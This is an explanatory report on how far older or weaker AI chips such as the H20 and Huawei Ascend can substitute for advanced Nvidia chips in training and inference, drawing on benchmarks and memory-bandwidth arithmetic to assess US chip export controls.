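# How far weaker and older AI chips can replace advanced ones in training and in inference

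## Background: training, inference, and what it means for one chip to replace another

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for matrix arithmetic, the many simultaneous multiplications and additions that AI models require. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The Chinese company Huawei sells a rival line called Ascend. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers.

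A common claim is that developers can run a finished model on weaker, older or memory-rich chips, but can train a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) from scratch only on large clusters of the best chips with fast networks between them. On this view, US limits on chip exports slow the development of AI in China more than its deployment.

The first of those sentences is about hardware and the second is about policy, and the first could be true even if the second is false. For example, Chinese companies might get enough good chips for training but still have too few chips of any kind to serve their users.

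### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. After "The train leaves from platform", it might give "nine" a low probability. If the next word is "nine", the software works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, then adjusts every parameter slightly. This repeats for trillions more tokens. One chip would take far too long, so developers split each step across thousands or tens of thousands of chips. The chips have to combine their results before the next step can start, so one slow chip or link delays all the others.

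Reinforcement learning comes later. For example, the model might write 64 answers to a problem about splitting a restaurant bill among seven people, one of whom drank no wine. A program checks each answer against the correct sum, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make whatever led to the right answers more likely. Engineers call each attempt a rollout. Writing a rollout is inference, although it happens during training, so the two kinds of work overlap more than the claim suggests.

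In inference proper, a model responds to requests without changing its parameters. If a traveller photographs a menu and asks a chatbot to translate it, the model reads the request and writes its reply token by token. Each user's request can be processed independently, so an operator can serve a million people from many small, separate groups of chips. This is the simplest reason to expect that modest hardware will be enough.

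### The four properties that matter

Most datasheets list **arithmetic speed** first, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s); one TFLOP/s is a trillion per second. The figure means little without the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number: 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits makes calculations faster but less exact, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 102 chips, explains that each halving of the bits usually doubles the speed.

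Chipmakers also have some freedom in which performance figures they quote. Nvidia lists its H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP16, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half of the multiplications when half of the numbers are zero. Lenovo Press gives both figures for the H200, which has the same processor: 1,979 TFLOP/s with sparsity and 990 without it (the "dense" figure). Even the dense figure is a maximum. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman (2025) cite trials in which the H100 reached 700 to 750 TFLOP/s.

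**Memory capacity** limits how much of a model one chip can hold. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in FP16, which uses two bytes per parameter. An H200 has 141 GB, so it can hold the model but has almost no memory left for running it. An H100 has 80 GB and can hold the model only if the operator stores its parameters in fewer bits.

**Memory bandwidth** is the rate at which the processor can read that memory. The H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so it can read all of its memory in 24 milliseconds. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has more memory but lower bandwidth, and takes 80 milliseconds. If data arrives too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares a chip with this problem to a fast chef whose pantry is at the end of a narrow hallway. The Institute for Progress gives the rule of thumb that training is usually limited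 by arithmetic speed and inference by memory bandwidth.

**Network bandwidth** is the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. A scale-up network provides fast connections within a small group of chips, such as eight Nvidia chips on one board or 72 in one rack, connected by Nvidia's NVLink. A scale-out network connects many such groups into a cluster over InfiniBand or Ethernet and is much slower. For the eight-chip B300 board, Nvidia lists a total bandwidth of 14.4 TB per second for NVLink and 1.6 TB per second for the scale-out ports. Huawei puts its weaker chips into larger scale-up groups. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of them.

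The table gives peak dense speed in FP16, a format that all nine chips can handle.

| Chip | Year | Arithmetic speed, dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up bandwidth per chip (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.5 (40 GB version) | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2023 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
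| Nvidia H20 | 2023 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024–25 | 752–800 | 128 | 3.2 | 540–784 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 425–486 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | 2,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 425–547 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | 1,680 |

The 910C has ranges because the sources disagree. Blablová and Rahman give the lower figures, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the higher ones. The two 950 chips, which share one processor design, have ranges because Huawei sells versions with different numbers of working cores. The top version of the 950DT reaches 547 TFLOP/s, while the 950DTs in Huawei's 64-chip cabinet work out at 486 each and those in its eight-chip server at 425. The 950PR also went on sale in a card with 112 GB of memory instead of the full 128.

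Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market. The H800 is an H100 with slower links between chips. The H20 keeps the H100's fast links and has more memory, but loses most of the arithmetic speed.

Comparing chips in FP16 makes some look better than they would at lower precision. The H-series does not natively support formats below FP8, while the B300 and the Ascend 950 support FP4, which speeds up the B300 unusually much. In FP16, a B300 is about 4.1 times as fast as the top version of the Ascend 950DT. In FP4, it is 6.75 times as fast, according to Epoch AI.

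An older chip is also not necessarily memory-rich, though the claim treats the two as the same. Over the long run, arithmetic speed has outpaced memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that from the mid-2000s to 2025, the FP16 speed of Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years and their memory bandwidth about every 3.3 years. An old chip should therefore lag less in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, but this depends on the number format and the chip generation. Nvidia's preliminary figures for its newest chip, the Rubin, are 4,000 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, about 4 times and 6.6 times the H100's. The H100 thus lags the Rubin more in memory bandwidth than in FP16 arithmetic. In FP8 the order reverses, because the Rubin's arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast as the H100's.

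### Replacement ratio and elasticity

The replacement ratio is the number of weaker chips needed to do the same work as one stronger chip on a given task. Matching one H100 takes 6.7 H20s in arithmetic speed, but a single H20 is more than enough in memory bandwidth. Real jobs depend on both, and on the network, so only a test on a particular job can determine its ratio.

Replacing one advanced chip with several weaker ones does not necessarily cost more. Blablová and Rahman note that Huawei's Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C, had a little over a third of the H100's arithmetic speed and sold for about $16,000, against $44,000 for the H100. The two chips therefore offered about the same arithmetic speed per dollar. The number of chips needed matters more when a buyer cannot get as many as it wants, or lacks the power and the network to run them all.

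The ratio may also change as a buyer replaces more of its strong chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another as their proportions change. The elasticity is infinite for banknotes, because four fives replace a twenty however many of each someone has. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since extra left shoes can't make up for a missing right one. Chips can fall anywhere between these extremes. An operator might need two weak chips for each strong one when replacing the first tenth of its strong chips, then three, then five, because the weak chips spend more of their time exchanging data as their number grows.

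"Easier to substitute" can mean that few weak chips are needed to replace one strong chip, or that the ratio stays constant as the task grows. Suppose seven weak chips replace one strong chip in some task at any scale. The ratio is poor, but the elasticity is infinite, and a country with enough money, factories and electricity can do as much of the task as it likes. In a second task, two weak chips replace one strong chip in a small cluster, but beyond some size no number of weak chips is enough. Export controls that deny a country the best chips would stop it from doing the second task beyond that size, but would only make the first more expensive.

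Much of the public debate over Chinese chips is about elasticity. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls AI a parallel computing problem and asks of China, "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together". He assumes that the number of weaker chips needed to replace an advanced one stays constant. ChinaTalk replies that in a large training run, communication between chips becomes the main constraint, until extra chips add nothing. It argues from hardware principles, using two imaginary countries with equal total computing power but very different chips, and does not measure where the limit lies.

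Analysts also make Huang's assumption when they add up different chips in "H100-equivalents". Epoch AI, for example, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and converts them to 880,000 H100s based on arithmetic performance. This applies one fixed ratio to each type of chip, whatever the task or cluster size. Epoch AI acknowledges that the unit leaves out memory, software and the size of the scale-up group.

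### Why the difference matters to export policy

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, when it barred chips at least as capable as the A100. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, the aim was to hinder China's ability to "develop or run AI models at scale". Whether one rule can do both depends on how training and inference differ. If weak chips suffice for inference, a ban on strong ones holds back new models but leaves Chinese companies free to deploy the models they have. To slow deployment too, a government would have to restrict memory-rich chips or the total number of chips of every kind. If inference at scale also needs the best chips, the same ban slows both. And if enough weak chips can pretrain a frontier model, the ban makes development more expensive without preventing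 it. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of the H200, which has the arithmetic speed of an H100 and over 40 percent more memory bandwidth.

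## Why running a model depends on memory more than on arithmetic speed

Suppose a tenant pastes a 20,000-token lease into a chatbot and asks whether she may keep a dog, and the chatbot replies in 200 tokens. The chip reads the lease in a phase called prefill and writes the reply in a phase called decode. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode. The claim that weaker chips are good enough for inference applies mostly to decode.

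### What the chip does in each phase

A language model is a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. In prefill, the chip already has all 20,000 tokens of the lease, so it can process them in parallel. It loads one layer's parameters from memory, applies them to every token, and then moves on to the next layer, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each load from memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. If it is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token, each token needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can read 70 GB in 21 milliseconds. Its 8-bit speed without sparsity is 1,979 TFLOP/s (the same number that Nvidia quotes for FP16 with sparsity), so the arithmetic for a 20,000-token prompt takes 1.4 seconds, and the memory is idle for almost all of that time. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang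 and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on an A100, where a 4,000-token prompt left about 97 percent of the memory bandwidth idle and a 16,000-token prompt left over 99 percent idle.

Decode is different because each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must generate them one at a time. For every token, it loads all 70 GB of parameters again and uses each one once. On the H100, the loading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds.

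In a test reported in *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026), cutting the processor's cache to a sixteenth of its size raised memory traffic by up to four times in prefill. It barely changed traffic in decode, which was hardly using the cache because it can reuse so little data.

The parameters are not all that the chip has to load. In every layer, the model compares the new token with each earlier token to decide how much attention to pay to it. For this it needs two lists of numbers per earlier token, a "key" for the comparison and a "value" with the content to pass on. Recomputing them at every step would mean reading the whole lease again for each word of the reply, so the chip stores them in memory as the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size:

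KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

A model stores keys and values for every token in its context. Each layer does this for several heads, which are separate comparisons that the layer runs in parallel. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, so the keys and values take about 330 KB per token in 16-bit numbers. A lease of about 20,000 tokens takes up 6.6 GB, and a context of 128K tokens takes up 42.9 GB, more than half of an H100's memory.

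The H20 is slower than the H100 at 8-bit arithmetic (296 TFLOP/s against 1,979) but reads memory faster (4.0 TB/s against 3.35). At these peak rates, and leaving out the arithmetic of attention, the H20 would take 9.5 seconds to read the lease in the tenant's request, and the H100 would take 1.4. The H20 would then write the reply in 3.8 seconds, against 4.6 for the H100. It would finish about seven seconds later overall, and would finish first only if the reply were longer than roughly 2,200 tokens.

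### Two limits on decode

A chip that served one request at a time would leave nearly all of its arithmetic capacity unused, so operators group requests into batches. In each decode step, the chip loads the parameters once and generates one token for every request in the batch. Adding a request to the batch therefore increases the arithmetic without requiring the chip to load the parameters again.

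Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models the time per step as the longer of two times, one for reading memory and one for arithmetic. Turned round, this gives the speed:

steps per second = the smaller of B ÷ (W + b × K) and C ÷ (2 × N × b)

B is memory bandwidth, W the size of the parameters in bytes, b the batch size and K the KV cache of one request. C is arithmetic speed and N the number of parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, with the KV cache left out for now, one chip of each kind gives these figures:

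| Requests in the batch | H20, steps per second | H100, steps per second | H20, total tokens per second | H100, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 57 | 48 | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 44 | 48 | 48 | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 21 | 48 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 295 | 7 | 48 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at a batch of 37 requests. Beyond that, each extra request slows down all the others, and total output stays the same. The H100 overtakes it at batches above 44 and doesn't reach its own arithmetic limit until 295. One H20 does the work of 1.2 H100s in small batches, but it takes 6.7 H20s to match one H100 in the largest. The replacement ratio for a single model on the same two chips therefore changes by a factor of eight with the number of simultaneous users.

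Real chips fall short of these peak figures. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) reports that an A100 running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 11.9 to 13.6 milliseconds per token, compared with the 8.4 that peak memory bandwidth would allow. Arithmetic can fall further short of its peak than memory bandwidth does. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, reached 93 percent of nominal memory bandwidth in decode but only 49 percent of peak arithmetic in prefill. If the H20 reached the same percentages, arithmetic would become its limit at a batch of about 20.

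### Where the memory fills up

The table also sets no limit on how many requests fit in memory. After loading the parameters, an H100 has 10 GB left and an H20 has 26 GB. Each request of 4,000 tokens needs a 1.3 GB KV cache, so the H100 has room for seven requests and the H20 for nineteen. Neither can hold a batch of 44. Both chips take 24 milliseconds to read their entire memory, so with full memory they run about the same number of steps per second, and the H20 generates around 2.7 times as many tokens because it serves more requests.

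An operator would more likely split one copy of the model across a board of eight chips, so that the parameters take up 70 GB once instead of eight times. The formula still applies if we add together the eight chips' bandwidth, arithmetic and memory, although this ignores the time they spend exchanging data. With 1,000 tokens per request, eight H100s would then write more than four times as many tokens per second as eight H20s. The two boards would be equally fast at around 4,300 tokens per request. At 32,000, the H20s would be about a fifth faster, because the KV caches fill the memory before the batch is large enough to use all of the H20s' arithmetic capacity.

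The benefit of extra memory capacity is also limited. Erdil points out that an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so a service that promises each user more than about 41 tokens per second could not use a larger memory at the same bandwidth.

### The 20 percent figure

Many arguments about export policy rest on the claim that the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. It comes from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that the H20 was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference". They wrote this on 9 November 2023, when Nvidia had samples of the chip but had not begun mass production. The Institute for Progress (IFP) repeated the figure in 2025, citing SemiAnalysis.

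In *Ban the H20*, an essay for ChinaTalk, Somala writes that the H20 has 20 percent higher peak tokens per second than the H100 and 25 percent lower latency per token "at low batch sizes", but he names no model or test. The H20 has 1.19 times the H100's memory bandwidth, so the 20 percent gain is about what the formula predicts for small batches. Bandwidth alone would cut the latency by only 16 percent.

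The figure is credible for decode with few simultaneous requests, and for longer contexts. It does not hold for prefill, where the H20 is 6.7 times slower at peak, or for short chats in large batches, which are common in commercial use. In Erdil's model, the best trade-off between speed and price for Llama 3 70B on H100s is a batch of 136 spread over seven chips. At that batch size, the H100 is about three times as fast as the H20 by the simple formula.

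Somala also reports that GPUs typically use about 10 percent of their arithmetic capacity when they generate tokens, and 30 to 50 percent in training. In the example above, an H100 reaches 10 percent at a batch size of about 30. Training uses more because, as in prefill, the chip has the whole text in advance and can process all of it together.

### What shifts the balance

Long contexts make decode even more limited by memory, and AI agents have very long contexts. Jiang, Glušac and colleagues analysed 357,149 steps from coding agents, where each step is one call to the model. The median step added 875 new tokens to 118,656 that the model had already processed, and generated 214 more. For a model like Llama 3 70B, the median session would need 22.6 GB of KV cache at its peak, and one session in ten would need more than 73.9 GB. If the operator keeps the cache between steps, prefill only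 has to process the 875 new tokens. This suits a chip like the H20, as long as there is somewhere to store the cache. The model's parameters and the median step's context together take up about 110 GB, more than an H20 or an H100 can hold.

Lower-precision numbers reduce the H20's advantage over the H100. Storing the parameters in 4 bits halves the data each chip has to load, which doubles its memory limit. Neither chip has native 4-bit arithmetic, so their arithmetic limits stay the same. The H20 now reaches its arithmetic limit at a batch size of about 18, and the H100 overtakes it at 22. On a chip that can calculate in FP4, such as the B300 or the Ascend 950, both limits double, so the batch size at which they cross does not change. Operators can reduce precision only so far. Patel and Singh describe methods that store parameters in three or four bits with little loss of accuracy, but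 Wei and colleagues kept decode in 16 bits because small errors accumulate over a long output.

Most large recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and this suits the H20. According to Tech Buzz China's *Why Everyone in China Wants an AI Inference Chip* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan 3 has 295 billion parameters and activates 21 billion per token. With a large batch, the chips still have to load nearly all the parameters, because different requests use different experts, but the arithmetic per token falls to a fourteenth of what using every parameter would require. By the weights-only formula, arithmetic speed would become the limit for a group of H20s at a batch of about 520 instead of 37.

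Another technique, speculative decoding, uses spare arithmetic capacity to read memory less often. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, a little like prefill. Erdil estimates that if the large model accepts 80 percent of the drafts, Llama 3 70B produces 66 percent more tokens per second on H100s at the same cost per token. Chips with little spare arithmetic capacity gain less from this technique.

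Changing the KV cache itself has the largest effect. In the original design, every head kept its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads that share 8 sets, which makes the cache eight times smaller. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one short compressed list per token and computes each head's keys and values from it during decode. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts the cache of DeepSeek-V3 at 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, 57 times smaller than the 65,536 bytes of the original design.

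DeepSeek-V3's attention reduces the demand on memory but requires more arithmetic. Erdil calculates that it takes four times as many operations as ordinary attention, and concludes that models using it tend to be limited by arithmetic speed in long contexts, where other models are limited by memory. Somala agrees that arithmetic is the limit in short and medium contexts, but expects memory to be the limit again once the context is long enough.

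Which of them is right depends on the chip. Under Erdil's formula, the original attention design needs about one operation per byte of cache read, Llama's shared version about 8, and DeepSeek-V3's about 230, whatever the context length. In the time it takes to read one byte, an H20 can do 37 FP16 operations and an H100 can do 295. Arithmetic speed therefore limits an H20 running DeepSeek's attention, while an H100's arithmetic and memory speeds are nearly balanced. Memory capacity can still limit how many long requests fit on the chip, which is perhaps the stronger part of Somala's case.

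DeepSeek has continued in the same direction with V4, which it says needs 73 percent fewer operations per token than V3.2 and 90 percent less memory for the KV cache, according to Tech Buzz China. The cache does seem to be very small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PDD*, calculate that 80 requests of 64,000 tokens each together need at least 23 GB of cache on V4-Pro. Llama 3 70B would need 21 GB for one such request.

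### Putting the phases on different chips

The two phases strain different parts of a chip, so an operator can try to match each kind of request to the hardware that suits it. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demystifying Cost-Efficiency in LLM Serving over Heterogeneous GPUs*, using two Llama 3 models on six types of rented GPU. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the H100 and A100 did well on long prompts with short answers, while cheaper workstation cards (the A40, A6000 and L40) gave more throughput per dollar on short prompts with long answers. Choosing the right card improved cost-efficiency by up to 2.27 times. The researchers also wrote software that picks a mix of GPUs for a given budget and divides the requests among them, which achieved up to 41 percent more throughput than a fleet of a single type at the same price.

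In that study each request stayed on one group of chips from start to finish. Operators can also split a request, using one set of chips for the prefill and another for the decode, which also keeps a long prompt from holding up other users' replies. The KV cache then has to move between the two sets, and it can be large. An 8,000-token prompt to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B produces about 2 GB of cache in 16-bit numbers. Wei and colleagues put the transfer at 100 to 200 milliseconds over a 100-gigabit network. Their system hides most of the delay by sending each layer's part of the cache while the chip is still working on the later layers.

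Chips from different makers may also store the same cache in different number formats and orders, which makes it harder to transfer. Wei and colleagues paired one A100 with four Blackhole cards from the Canadian company Tenstorrent, which cost about $1,300 each and use ordinary graphics memory. The Tenstorrent cards did the prefill in 8 bits and sent the cache unconverted, and the A100 converted it to 16 bits while reading it. On the three larger models, this mixed system handled 1.85 to 3.2 times as many requests within the latency targets as two A100s splitting the work the same way. On the smallest model with 512-token prompts, it handled fewer (24 requests per second against 45.6), because one A100 could process such short prompts faster than the four Tenstorrent cards. The tests did not cache earlier parts of a conversation. An agent that reuses 95 percent of its context would have much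 less prefill to hand over, so the gain would probably be smaller.

Wang and colleagues tried the split on a larger scale, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and traffic modelled on real agents. In one data centre, 43 H100 servers did the prefill and a little decode, and in another, 32 H200 servers did most of the decode. Together they handled 11.5 requests per second, against 9.0 for 88 H100 servers in one place, and did 32 to 37.5 percent more work for the same money. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so the improvement came from its larger and faster memory. Two 10-gigabit lines connected the sites, and the largest caches took almost 20 seconds to cross. Meanwhile, a few H100s near the prefill servers started writing the reply, and the H200s took over when the cache arrived. Those H100s wrote 6 percent of all tokens.

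The same researchers also tested accelerators from five unnamed vendors against a server of eight H100s. The results show that decode is not always the easier phase for weaker hardware. One vendor's chip reached 81 percent of the H100's throughput in prefill and 210 percent in decode. But three of the five did worse in decode than in prefill, and the weakest reached 25 percent in prefill and 3.5 percent in decode. Every chip had to meet a set response time, and a chip with too little memory bandwidth can't make up the lost time with faster arithmetic.

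Separating prefill from decode also doesn't help when there is little prefill to move. In the simulations in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026), keeping the phases together was best for every model when the output was at least as long as the input. With long prompts, separating them helped seven of the eight models but was about 5 percent worse for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Chips built for one phase

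If prefill needs little memory bandwidth and decode needs little arithmetic, a designer can make a separate chip for each and leave out the hardware that would sit idle. *SPAD* (2025) simulates two such chips. The decode chip has less arithmetic and smaller caches than an H100, uses 36 percent less silicon and keeps 97 percent of the H100's decode performance on average. It falls behind only at batches of 256 or more, close to the size at which, by the formula above, arithmetic begins to limit the H100 itself. The prefill chip costs about half as much to make as an H100 and uses graphics memory in place of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory beside the processor on most AI chips. Wei and colleagues estimate that HBM accounts for 18 percent of the manufacturing cost of an A100 and 45 percent of that of Nvidia's B200.

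Cards from the American company Groq have no HBM and keep everything in memory on the processor itself, which runs at 80 TB/s but holds only 230 MB. Usami and colleagues needed 72 cards for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is nearly the largest model that would fit on them. The system wrote a token every 3 milliseconds for a single user, about four times as fast as one A100. The A100 had a higher total output than the Groq system once it served more than four users at a time, and it was far faster at prefill, with up to 16,000 tokens per second against fewer than 400. Some of that gap is due to software, because the Groq program read the prompt one token at a time and could handle only one request. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and built a Groq accelerator into its Vera Rubin platform, according to Tech Buzz China.

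Huawei splits the work less drastically, selling the Ascend 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the 950DT for decode and training. The two share a processor design, so they should read a long prompt at a similar speed, but the 950PR has much slower memory. For the 70 GB model in the example, memory limits decode to 20 to 23 steps per second on the 950PR and 57 on the 950DT. The 950DT matches the H20 in small batches and, because its FP16 speed is about three times the H20's, should keep up that rate in batches about three times as large. But the 950DT depends on HBM, which Epoch AI identifies as the main bottleneck in Huawei's chip production, and decode is the phase that most needs it.

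## Where inference also needs new and closely connected chips

The examples so far have mostly used a model with 70 billion parameters, which fits on one chip or one board of eight. The strongest openly available models are ten to forty times larger. To serve one of these cheaply, an operator has to spread a single copy over dozens of chips, which exchange data more than a hundred times for every token. Chips that run a small model well can be many times slower than new ones at this work.

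### Spreading the experts over many chips

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB of memory in a server with eight H100s. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, enough to hold them. Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 TB even at 4 bits each. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the model does not fit on a newer server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

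Most layers of DeepSeek-R1 contain 256 experts, and a small part of the model called the router picks eight of them for each token. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes two ways to run such a model on 64 chips. The operator can run eight independent copies, one per eight-chip server, so that each chip holds 32 experts from each layer. Or it can spread one copy over all 64 chips, with four experts per layer on each, which engineers call wide expert parallelism. In this arrangement, each chip also keeps its own copy of the 30 to 40 billion parameters that all tokens use.

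Spreading a model's experts across 64 chips instead of eight suits decode because decode spends most of its time loading parameters. Each chip stores roughly 45 GB of parameters instead of 115 GB, so it has less to load in each step and more room for KV caches. Each expert also receives tokens from all 64 chips, so a single load from memory serves eight times as many tokens.

The drawback is network traffic. Inside DeepSeek-R1, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers, about 14 KB in FP16. At each of the 58 layers that have experts, the chip sends this list to the eight chosen experts, most of which are on other chips, and gets eight lists back. That comes to about 13 MB per token, sent in 116 steps, two per layer, that have to happen one after another.

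If each chip serves 100 requests at once, it sends about 1.3 GB in every decode step. NVLink on Nvidia's newer chips carries 900 GB per second in each direction (the 1,800 in the table of chips counts both) and would take 1.5 milliseconds to send this. The links between servers typically carry 50 to 100 GB per second and would take 13 to 27 milliseconds. At 20 tokens per second per user, the whole step can take at most 50 milliseconds.

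Ordinary Nvidia servers connect only eight chips over NVLink, their fast network. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 racks connect 72 chips of the B200 and B300 generations, so all 64 chips in the example can communicate over NVLink.

### 384 weaker chips on one network

Huawei got a similar result with weaker chips and a larger fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips so that each can exchange data directly with any other. Zuo, Lin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on it, with prefill and decode on separate groups of chips (*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 2025). For decode, they spread the experts over 320 processor dies (a 910C contains two), so that each die held one expert per layer. The software also split each batch in half and computed on one half while data for the other crossed the network.

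The researchers ran the model in INT8, an 8-bit integer format. With prompts of 4,000 tokens, each prefill chip processed 6,688 tokens per second. Each decode chip generated 1,943 tokens per second with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token for each user, and 538 with a limit of 15 milliseconds. Raising the guaranteed speed from 20 to 67 tokens per second per user reduced decode throughput by 72 percent. Accuracy on 16 benchmarks was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

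Zuo and colleagues also report more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed than the published results for the H100 and H800. That ratio measures how well the software uses a chip. The chip itself is slower than an H100, as their figures imply a peak of about 1,500 TFLOP/s in INT8, against 1,979 for the H100 in FP8. Most of the researchers work for Huawei, which sells the system. Even so, the results are good evidence that chips weaker than an H100 can serve a very large mixture of experts if the network between them is fast enough.

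### The InferenceX benchmark

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, which it launched in October 2025 as InferenceMAX. For each combination of chip, model and software, the benchmark gradually increases the number of simultaneous requests. It records how fast each user receives tokens and the throughput, which is the total number of tokens per second divided by the number of chips. Serving more users at once raises throughput but slows the speed for each user, so each chip's results form a curve instead of a single score.

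The standard tests use random text, with either 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output or 1,000 of each. They do not reuse KV caches from earlier requests. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, which replays 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using the coding agent Claude Code. Anyone can inspect the code and logs. Nvidia and AMD provide hardware and help to tune the software. The chips that Quilici and colleagues listed in August included none from China.

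SemiAnalysis calculates cost per token by dividing its estimate of what a large cloud company pays per hour to own and run a chip by the chip's throughput. Its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts that cost at $1.17 for an H100, $1.22 for an H200, $2.26 for a B300 in an eight-chip server and $2.31 for one in a GB300 rack.

The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1 in 8 bits with long prompts. Tokens include the input, which makes up eight ninths of the total. The H100 and H200 figures come from separate SemiAnalysis comparisons, each against a GB300 rack running at the same speed per user.

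| Older chip | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Tokens/s per chip: older chip | Tokens/s per chip: GB300 rack | Cost per million tokens: older chip | Cost per million tokens: GB300 rack | Million tokens/s per megawatt: older chip | Million tokens/s per megawatt: GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 45 | 740 | 8,703 | $0.44 | $0.07 | 0.54 | 4.11 |
| H100 | 71 | 281 | 7,167 | $1.16 | $0.09 | 0.20 | 3.38 |
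| H100 | 97 | 154 | 5,528 | $2.11 | $0.12 | 0.11 | 2.61 |
| H200 | 57 | 1,302 | 8,552 | $0.26 | $0.08 | 0.95 | 4.03 |
| H200 | 94 | 779 | 5,667 | $0.43 | $0.11 | 0.57 | 2.67 |
| H200 | 130 | 611 | 3,404 | $0.55 | $0.19 | 0.45 | 1.61 |

SemiAnalysis warns that its ratios are approximate because, when it calculates costs for systems with separate prefill and decode chips, it divides by only one of the two groups. But the ratios are large. A B300 has 2.3 times the H100's FP16 speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, yet in a rack it processes 12 times as many tokens at the lowest speed and 36 times as many at the highest.

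At about 95 tokens per second per user, the H200 processes five times as many tokens as the H100, even though its memory bandwidth is only 43 percent higher. The most likely reason is that eight H200s can hold the whole model, while the H100s have to send traffic between experts over the slower network that connects their servers.

The H100 does worse relative to the GB300 NVL72 rack when prompts are short and decode makes up more of the work, which suggests that decode is not the phase that tolerates old chips. For short prompts, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* puts the H100's cost per token at 15 times the rack's at 40 tokens per second per user and 49 times at 99.

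### Where the rack stops helping

A B300 in an eight-chip server has the same processor as a B300 in a rack, so comparing them shows what the network contributes. In the 4-bit test with long prompts, at the lowest of three speeds, a million tokens cost $0.080 on the server and $0.052 on the rack. At the middle speed they cost $0.366 on the server and $0.135 on the rack. At the highest speed the costs were almost equal, at $0.651 and $0.667.

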